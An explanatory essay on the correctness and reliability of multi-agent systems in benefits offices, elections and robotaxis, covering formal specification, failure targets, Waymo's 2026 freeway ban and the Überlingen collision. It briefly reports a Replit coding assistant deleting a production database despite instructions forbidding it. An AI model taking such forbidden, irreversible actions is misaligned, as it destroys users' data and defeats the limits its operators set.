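# Correctness and reliability of multi-agent systems in socially significant applications

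## What multi-agent systems are and what it means for one to be correct

An agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another through messages, shared data or a shared environment. Examples include warehouse robots that share a floor, trading programs on one exchange, and chatbots that divide up an office task. Computer scientists had most of the vocabulary for such systems by the mid-1990s. People now also want to use them in elections, hospitals, road traffic and public offices, where a wrong action can injure somebody or take away something they have a right to, so it matters a good deal what "correct" means.

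The usual definition of an agent goes back to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995. As *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) recounts it, an agent is a computing system that sits in some environment and acts there flexibly, without direct human intervention, to meet its design objectives. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) describes a loop in which the agent acts, observes how its environment changed, updates its record of the environment and decides what to do next, if anything. A thermostat does roughly this too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) concludes that one could credit a thermostat with a goal, but that its behaviour is too simple for this to be useful. The boundary of the concept is therefore vague, but this causes little trouble in practice.

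*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how several agents interact. Two companies share a river, and at every step each of them either treats its wastewater or discharges it raw. If both treat it, the water quality improves by a level. If both discharge it raw, the quality gets worse. If the water is at its normal level and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality has a 50% chance of going up and a 50% chance of going down. Neither company can guarantee clean water by treating its own wastewater, because the effect of each action depends on what the other company does at the same time. Botti's definition of a multi-agent system adds that no single agent could reach the overall objectives alone. That seems too narrow, since the two companies have no overall objective, and neither do the cars at a junction.

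### Classical agents and language-model agents

A classical agent follows decision rules that a programmer wrote down, so anyone who can read the program can trace why the agent acted as it did. The best-known design stores beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the agent's record of the world, which may be wrong. A desire is a state of the world that the agent aims at, and desires may contradict one another. An intention is a desire that the program has adopted for active pursuit, and intentions have to be consistent. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the agent updates its beliefs, a function generates desires from those beliefs and the current intentions, a filter keeps the desires that look achievable, and each resulting intention points to a plan, which determines the next action. The agent keeps to an intention while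 conditions hold instead of replanning at every disturbance, and *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) credits this commitment with making its behaviour predictable.

A language-model agent takes its decisions from a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and acts by calling software tools such as a database query or a payment function. The code around the model may be short and readable, but the decision rule is in the model's billions of numerical weights, which Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe as a black box. The same prompt can also produce different responses at different times. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact a programmer adds to a classical knowledge base stays there, while a fact typed into a prompt lasts only for that session and doesn't change the model's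 weights, which stay the same unless somebody retrains the model. This difference matters to anyone who has to keep a system in line with changing rules.

Language-model agents also have some advantages over classical rule-based programs. A classical program cannot answer a question that falls outside its rules, and the slow work of writing rules by hand for every case has held such systems back for decades. Language-model agents can cope with untidy input. They can also talk to one another in ordinary sentences, whereas classical agents attach a label to each message that marks it as, for instance, a request. But ordinary sentences can be ambiguous. *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving agent that tells others to slow down because of road conditions, which the others may take to mean quite different amounts of slowing.

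Botti regards "agentic AI" as a new name for old ideas, which seems right as far as vocabulary goes. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* maps beliefs to memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. The old ideas never formed a single tradition, though. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates an engineering view, in which an agent is a tool for routine tasks, from a cognitive science view, in which it models human thought. Sharing a vocabulary with older agents also does not restore the readable rule that connected their beliefs to their actions, which was the valuable part for correctness. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* therefore lets the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules outside the model govern which of them the agent adopts.

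### Socially significant uses

Fisher and colleagues call an action safety-critical if its failure could kill people or significantly damage property or the environment. Social significance is broader and covers any application that can do severe or irreversible harm if it makes an error, that affects a great many people, or that somebody's rights or a public decision depend on. For example, a family wrongly refused housing benefit can lose its home, even though the refusal doesn't directly kill anyone or damage anything.

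Voting qualifies on the last ground. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) models a simplified postal vote as a set of voters and one election authority, who go through four phases: collecting voting declarations, preparing and distributing the election packages, casting the ballots, and tallying them. It uses the model to check a form of resistance to ballot stuffing, the addition of votes that no entitled voter cast. The model treats voters as agents, although they are people and not software, because an election can go wrong through what people do as well as through what programs do. *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* (2022) takes the approach beyond toy cases by studying the Polish postal vote of 2020.

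In health care, Gal and Grosz mention agents that coordinate treatment for patients who see several providers. Their transport example is the autonomous vehicle, which must avoid conflict with drivers and pedestrians who are not on its team and have no common destination with it. In public services, an office could hand each stage of a benefit claim to a different agent.

### An invented benefits office

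Suppose an ordinary benefits office runs on three agents. An intake agent reads incoming claims and checks whether they are complete. An eligibility agent approves or rejects each complete claim. A payment agent pays the approved claims. Each could be a classical agent or a language-model agent.

The office needs a specification, which is a statement of what the system must and must not do, precise enough to check. Its first two requirements are that the system never pays a claim without a positive decision on that same claim, and that it eventually decides every complete claim.

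The rule about payment is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and the rule about decisions is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced this distinction, and Lamport later described it as the difference between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. An office needs both kinds of property, because it could satisfy the payment rule by never paying anybody.

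Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair: whatever follows it, the run stays outside P. It is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair. In symbols, with σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any continuation:

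- Safety: if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds together cover any requirement on a run.

If the payment agent pays claim 17 without a positive decision on it, an auditor can identify the moment at which the system broke the rule. If claim 18 has waited for three years, the auditor cannot show that the system has violated a requirement to decide every complete claim eventually, because a decision may still come. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "Every complete claim is decided within thirty days" is a safety property, because an auditor can identify a violation on day thirty-one.

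A "safety" property in this sense need not involve danger. Alpern and Schneider's examples include first come, first served, where the bad thing is only that someone is served out of turn.

### Correct but unreliable, reliable but incorrect

A system is correct if it satisfies its specification in every behaviour that the specification covers. Correctness is therefore always relative to a written specification. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) summarises a method of modelling the system, specifying its properties in logical formulas, and verifying that the system satisfies them.

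Reliability is how consistently a system meets its requirements over repeated use and changing conditions, and engineers usually express it as a rate or a probability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) lists it as one attribute of dependability, along with availability, integrity and others. A system can be correct without being reliable, and in a certain sense the reverse is also possible.

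A correct office can still be unreliable. Suppose a proof shows that the three programs satisfy both requirements, provided that the database returns what the agents stored in it. If a disk then begins to fail and loses one record in every few hundred, claims vanish and the office is unreliable, although the programs are still correct. Even if the disk works, the government may create a new kind of claim after a flood, for people who have no current address. If the specification covers only claims with an address, the eligibility agent could do anything with the new claims without contradicting the proof.

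In the reverse case, the specification also includes a legal rule that student grants do not count as income, but the eligibility agent counts them. The office is open day and night, answers within a second, gives the same answer to the same claim every time, and wrongly refuses students month after month. Fisher and colleagues use "reliability" in two ways. The office is very reliable if the word means that a service is available when people need it, but not if it means that the system meets its requirements consistently, because it breaks the grant rule on every claim that involves a student grant. A reliability figure is therefore of little use unless one knows which requirement it measures, and uptime is far easier to measure than the lawfulness of decisions. The error is also harder to notice because it is constant, so a dashboard that monitors outages and unusual fluctuations will show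 neither.

### The right specification

All of this takes the specification as given, but the specification may be bad. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 described validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?"

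An eligibility agent that refuses every claim would satisfy the office's two original requirements: no claim is paid without a positive decision, and every complete claim gets a decision. An intake agent that marks every claim as incomplete would also satisfy them, because no claim would then need a decision. In both cases the office would pass verification but be useless. The specification lacks a requirement that decisions follow the law and another that intake recognise complete claims. No proof about the programs would have revealed these omissions. Finding them takes people who know what the office is for, and claimants are probably among the best of them.

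Sometimes the specification is missing an exception. Fisher and colleagues note that a car may have to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. If the traffic rule has no exceptions, a car that provably never crosses the centre line would be correct under that rule but would crash in that situation.

### Correct agents in an incorrect system

A specification can describe each agent or the whole system. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that, in general, checking the agents separately is not enough to establish that the system is safe. In their proof, one agent only sends a number to its partner. The partner runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message. Together,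 they are dangerous on every input if the numbers match and safe on every input if they do not.

Testing the receiver with every possible message would expose the trap, but it would also reject the receiver in pairs where the sender's number cannot trigger the trap. So checking an agent in isolation passes some unsafe systems, while checking it against every conceivable partner rejects some safe ones. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) makes the corresponding argument about language models, that compliance by each component does not guarantee control of the network, but does not prove it as a theorem.

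A system can fail even when each agent meets its own specification and nobody designed the agents to cause the failure. Suppose the eligibility agent is specified to send an approval with the claimant's name whenever a claim qualifies, and the payment agent is specified to pay a claimant's open claim whenever an approval with that name arrives. A woman files one claim for heating and one for housing. The eligibility agent approves the heating claim, and the payment agent pays the housing claim. Both agents have met their specifications, but the office has paid a claim without a positive decision on it.

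Checking part by part can still work if each part's specification includes what it assumes about the others, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) takes a first step towards applying it to questions about what groups of agents can bring about. In the office, the payment agent would guarantee to pay only the claim whose number appears in an approval, assuming that approvals come only from the eligibility agent and only after a positive decision on that claim. If the eligibility agent sends approvals only after such decisions, the safety property holds for the whole office, provided someone also ensures that nothing else on the network can send an approval.

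## Why high-stakes social uses demand more than good average performance

A system that gets nearly everything right may still need proofs, exhaustive checks and audits, even though they are expensive. If the benefits office decides one million claims a year with 99.5% accuracy, it makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether that is tolerable, which depends on what a wrong decision does to a person and on who the 5,000 people are.

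If the errors fall at random, every claimant has a one in 200 chance of a wrong decision. When all 5,000 people with wrong decisions ask for a fresh one of the same accuracy, only about 25 get a wrong answer again. Suppose instead that the errors all come from the student-grant mistake. Of the million claims, 10,000 involve a grant, and counting it as income pushes half of those claimants over the limit. Students with grants then face a 50% error rate and everyone else faces none, but average accuracy is still 99.5%. A fresh decision helps none of the 5,000, because the agent applies the same mistaken rule again. In either case, an auditor who draws 200 decisions at random from the whole year would expect to find one error, which looks like ordinary noise. In the student-grant case, the auditor would find about 100 errors by drawing 200 claims from students with grants.

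### The case for stronger assurance

The argument that multi-agent systems in high-stakes social uses need more than good average performance has five premises. These premises support different kinds of assurance, and only some support using formal proof.

The harm can be severe or impossible to undo. A family that loses its home after a wrong refusal doesn't get it back when the office corrects the file. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of somebody's files as one failure each. They mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Their own safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

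safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given a violation]

Severity is scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high. This score is kept out of the overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine there. But the score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits one grave violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four minor ones. It seems better to set a separate limit for each kind of harm. If a harm can't be undone, the assurance also has to come before the action, either from a proof or exhaustive check that no run leads to the harm, or from a runtime monitor, which watches the system and blocks forbidden actions. The need for more than good average performance therefore supports formal verification, at least for outcomes that can be specified exactly.

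The same design runs in many places at once, so its errors are correlated. An eligibility agent that misreads the grant rule harms students everywhere it is used, while a caseworker who makes the same mistake harms only the claimants they handle. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to recall its entire fleet because its cars could drive into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles. Similar faults in May had caused seven incidents on Bay Area roads in one day, according to regulatory filings described in Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*.

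Correlated errors also weaken redundancy. If the office added a second agent to check the first, and each erred independently on 0.5% of claims, both would err on only 25 claims in a million. If both ran on the same language model, they could both err on as many as 5,000. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against simply multiplying the reliabilities of components. The risk of shared failures calls for looking for common causes, varying the components, rolling systems out gradually and having a way to stop every copy quickly. It also makes proof more worthwhile, because a proof about one program holds for every identical copy that runs under the conditions the proof assumes.

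The people at risk often did not choose the system and cannot check it. Road workers do not choose to have robotaxis drive past them, and claimants cannot take their claims to a competing office. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, complains that Waymo must tell California's regulators where its cars stop away from the curb and for how long, but redacts this from the public version. Hatlestad is campaigning against robotaxis, but researchers whose findings favour Waymo have a related complaint. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its mileage. People who cannot avoid or inspect a system need published evidence,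 independent testers and a regulator that can refuse permission. A formal proof helps them only if outsiders can read the specification and rerun the check, because otherwise they have to trust the vendor.

Somebody who loses a benefit or a vote also has a claim to know why, and to have any mistake corrected. Fisher and colleagues observe that certifiers sometimes have to ask why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has a wrong belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The speed would be the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ. For decisions about benefits, the suitable assurance is a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, together with an appeal to a person with the authority to reverse it. Proof helps little here, because it could establish that every refusal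 comes with a reason, but hardly that the reason is a good one. Redress also has limits. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Money can settle a dispute about a fare, but it cannot restore a vote once the winner has taken office.

Some participants gain by making the system fail. A failure rate is an average over the inputs that normally arrive, so it doesn't measure how often the system fails when an opponent chooses the inputs. If one wording in a million triggers a wrong payment, the office will lose almost nothing by chance, but a fraudster who discovers that wording can use it every day. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) links to a mild example, in which a prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto one San Francisco street. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate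 attacks from their measurements, so a high score on their metrics is no evidence about this risk. Assurance against it requires attack testing and an analysis of strategic ability, the power of an agent or group to bring about an outcome whatever the others do. Formal methods suit that analysis well because they can cover every strategy an opponent has in the model, but they will miss a strategy such as bribing an official unless someone has included it in the model.

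### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in older safety-critical industries long ago set numerical limits on how often severe harm may occur. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may injure people. Rabanser and colleagues give the best-known target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but the FAA's limit applies to each condition separately. Since an aircraft has many possible catastrophic conditions, the limit allows more than one catastrophe per billion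 hours for the aircraft as a whole.

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

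10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough estimate and a round number, and the FAA does not rely on it alone. Generally, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Manufacturers must check that failures they treat as independent really are, because a shared design error or a fire could defeat two systems at once. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, so manufacturers may rely on disciplined methods to specify, design and check them. The FAA also states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals.

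The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets reliability targets for protective functions in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety equipment such as emergency shut-down systems and railway signalling. One such function might be to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) describes four safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how dependably a function has to work. If a fatal accident would happen about once in ten years without the function, and the function cuts the risk by a factor of 80, the accident happens about once in 800 years. That reduction falls within SIL 1, the lowest level. The table combines IEC's risk-reduction factors with the corresponding failure probabilities. The hourly figures come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

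| Level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure when needed | Probability of failure per hour, for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, not below 10⁻⁵ as Rabanser and colleagues state. A SIL 4 function that had to act a million times could fail 10 to 100 times. The office's error rate of 0.5% would put it at SIL 2. The comparison is loose, because a safety function is usually a backup that acts when something else has gone wrong, whereas the eligibility agent is the main process and may have no backup.

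IEC explains the integrity levels as a response to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance rather than from worn-out hardware. It cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 control-system incidents, which traced 44% to the specification, 20% to changes after commissioning and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery. But software agents don't wear out, so most of their failures are likely to be systematic, and a failure rate calculated from component lifetimes would not include the student-grant error.

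### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo's strong average safety record makes it a good test of whether a good average is enough. The company's analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. The IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found 81% fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles, so the advantage probably doesn't result from how the company did its analysis.

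On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Sataua that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

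Waymo and the DMV can both be right because they are talking about different requirements. One limits the number of injuries per mile. The other is a safety property, which is that a car never enters an active closure. Millions of uneventful miles are evidence about the injury rate, but a single drive through the cones violates the safety property, even if nobody is standing there. It makes sense to be strict about this rule because other people rely on it for their own safety. Road workers can turn their backs to traffic because drivers stay out. A handful of incursions without injuries is not very reassuring either, since the crew may just have been working further along the road.

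The 82% figure also excludes freeways, the roads the ban concerns, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves them out, according to its safety page. Even on city streets, results vary widely by city. The IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may come from a system rather different from today's. Total crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. According to the Los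 Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

The DMV said it acted because the incursions kept recurring. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite those corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Similarly, most of the violations involving stopped school buses that federal investigators are now examining took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

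The ban does not cover city streets, where Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. It stays in force until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This seems proportionate, because the DMV wants evidence about the rule the cars broke, on the kind of road where they broke it, and a better average from city streets would not provide that.

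### Humans also make mistakes

Human drivers sometimes enter closed roads too, and human caseworkers misread rules. One objection to strict demands is therefore that a system should only have to do better than the people it replaces, since a higher standard keeps the worse option in place. This is persuasive when considering only the total number of errors. If agents would make 5,000 wrong decisions a year and people would make 20,000 equally harmful ones, insisting on perfection hurts 15,000 more claimants a year.

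If the 20,000 human errors are scattered and appeals correct most of them, they may still do less lasting damage than 5,000 errors that all fall on students and recur on appeal. People's errors can also be correlated, since one badly worded memo can mislead a whole office, so the difference is one of degree.

The choice of human drivers to compare the system with also matters. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the "average" driver includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired. A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. For the closure rule, the system should be compared with how often human drivers enter active freeway closures, which a benchmark of crashes on city streets does not measure.

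Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. His reason is mostly what the public will tolerate, which doesn't settle what a regulator should require. A fairer test would compare a system with the humans it would replace on each important requirement, and separately for each affected group. A system that does better on every comparison has a strong claim to replace them, whereas one that does better only overall may make some people worse off. Even this test would not cover people's claim to reasons and redress, or attacks that work on software but not on humans.

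### The cost of waiting

The other objection is that a strict standard takes time to meet, and people meanwhile suffer harm the system would have prevented. Waymo estimates that at four million miles a week its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This matches the rates on its safety page, which are 0.23 such crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.01 for Waymo, a difference of 0.88 crashes a week over four million miles. If Waymo had to stop its whole service for a year, there would be about 46 more serious-injury crashes, which anyone arguing for stricter assurance has to take seriously.

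The estimate of one serious-injury crash prevented every eight days assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Hatlestad reports that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger inside. If only two million of the four million weekly miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had 0.46 serious-injury crashes a week over those two million miles, compared with 0.04 for the robotaxis over all four million. The robotaxis would then prevent one such crash about every 17 days. Counting the empty miles that human taxis also drive would move the estimate back towards eight days, while counting passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus would move it the other way. Either way, robotaxis probably reduce serious-injury crashes, at least on city streets.

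This counts against forbidding any deployment until a system is fully proved correct, since nobody could currently prove that for a whole robotaxi in city traffic. It counts much less against California's ban, which covers only freeways. Weak assurance also causes delays. Waymo has now halted its freeway rides twice in one year, and the service might still be running if the corrections after May had worked.

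The objection is also stronger for some applications than for others. If an election authority counts by hand for one more election, the result comes some hours later, while a wrong result could stand for years. Delay at the benefits office does hurt claimants, who wait longer for money they need. But the office could let the agents approve straightforward claims now and leave every refusal to a caseworker until there is good evidence about the agents' refusals. It would occasionally pay someone it shouldn't, but it could usually correct the mistake later, and most claimants would get their money sooner.

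## How interaction between agents produces failures

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), found no technical defect in either aircraft. Each crew was following an instruction from a different recognised safety system.

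One system was air traffic control in Zurich, where a controller was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. The other was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device on board each aircraft that tracks others nearby. TCAS first sounds a warning and then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The devices on two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

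Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The last 50 seconds went as follows:

- 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS sounded a traffic warning in both cockpits.
- At 43 seconds, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic, and they began to do so.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain started down about two seconds later.
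- At 33 seconds, a pilot at the back of the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then placed the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left.
- At 13 seconds, the Boeing crew radioed that they were making a TCAS descent. The controller missed the message, partly because a third aircraft was calling him on another frequency.
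- At 8 seconds, TCAS issued "increase climb" in the Tupolev, which was still descending.

The controller had noticed the conflict at least a minute too late. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

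Yet even the late instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not issued advisories, according to BFU. In its comments on the investigation, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the advisories also kept the aircraft safely apart, as long as both crews obeyed them. So either system would have been enough without the other. In assume-guarantee terms, the controller's instruction was safe on the assumption that the Boeing stayed at its level, which its crew broke by obeying TCAS. The advisories were safe on the assumption that both crews followed them, which the Tupolev crew broke by obeying the controller.

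BFU lists both the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as immediate causes. But the crew's documents did not make clear whether the advisory or air traffic control took priority. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but another paragraph described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The TCAS pilot's guide described the device as, among other things, a "back-up" to controllers. BFU also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this as a systemic cause.

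The BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory whatever the controller says, and to develop a way of sending advisories to controllers automatically. These changes mainly affect how the collision-avoidance system and air traffic control work together. Formally verifying the collision-avoidance logic would not have prevented the collision, because a proof that the advisories are safe holds only if the crews follow them.

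### Errors along a chain

A team can also fail without any conflict of authority, simply because the work passes through many steps. Suppose that the first step of a task succeeds with probability p, and that the second also succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the first. Both then succeed with probability p × p. Each further independent step multiplies the result by p again, so for n steps:

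P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ

Suppose the three agents in the benefits office need 20 steps to process a claim, such as reading a payslip, matching a name and looking up a threshold. If each step is 99% reliable, all 20 succeed on 0.99²⁰ of claims, or 81.8%. In a year with a million claims, about 182,000 would contain at least one error. For 99.5% of claims to be error-free, each step could fail only about once in 4,000 times.

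The formula assumes that the steps fail independently. If they don't, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's probability of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. The separate error rates alone still limit how many claims the chain can spoil. Twenty steps that each fail on 1% of claims spoil at most 20% of claims, if no two errors fall on the same claim, and at least 1%, if all the errors fall on the same claims, perhaps because those documents are illegible. Correlated errors therefore make a chain look better, since the same number of mistakes affects fewer people.

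The calculation also treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic. A misspelt street name may not affect the decision, and a later agent may detect that a monthly wage is implausibly high and recheck the payslip.

### Checking and voting

An office can add such corrections deliberately. If a checker catches and corrects 90% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and 98.0% of claims come through without an error. A single check at the end would do about as well if it caught 90% of the faulty claims, but it would probably catch fewer, because the last agent may never see the payslip that the first one misread. It would also come too late for any payment that had already gone out. However, checking each step can create extra work. A checker that wrongly queried 2% of correct steps would raise about 400,000 needless queries a year.

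Another method is to have three agents carry out each step and go with the majority. For a yes-or-no question, the majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are. With independent agents, the probability is:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three agents each have a 1% error rate and err independently, taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Voting helps only if each agent is right more often than wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

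The benefit shrinks quickly if the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent still errs on 1% of cases, but in half of those cases all three err together because they share a misunderstanding. The majority is then wrong on about 0.51% of cases. Even a hundred agents with the same misunderstanding could not bring the rate below 0.5%, because they would all be wrong on the same cases.

| Arrangement | Errors per step | Claims with no error after 20 steps |
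|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 81.8% |
| One agent, with a checker that corrects 90% of errors | 0.1% | 98.0% |
| Majority of three independent agents | 0.03% | 99.4% |
| Majority of three agents that share half their errors | 0.51% | 90.3% |

Agents that run on the same language model tend to fail together in this way, and giving them different role descriptions is unlikely to prevent it. Experiments with debating agents are consistent with this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made reasoning errors less often but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. When teams of identical models failed, they had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more often failed to recover from a mistake.

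A debate also differs from a vote because the agents see one another's answers, so they may not stay independent. This can improve accuracy. Figures from Pitre and colleagues for six sets of questions imply that the initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. On ethical judgements, however, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%, which is a bad sign for benefit decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether somebody had a good reason for missing an appointment. It seems safer for each agent to record its answer and evidence before it sees the others', and for a lone dissent to trigger a fresh look at the file.

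### What error amplification measures

How a team is organised can matter more than how many agents it has. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. Their six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. They compared five architectures:

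- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents debate in rounds.
- Centralised agents receive work from an orchestrator, an agent that also checks their results.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also exchange messages directly.

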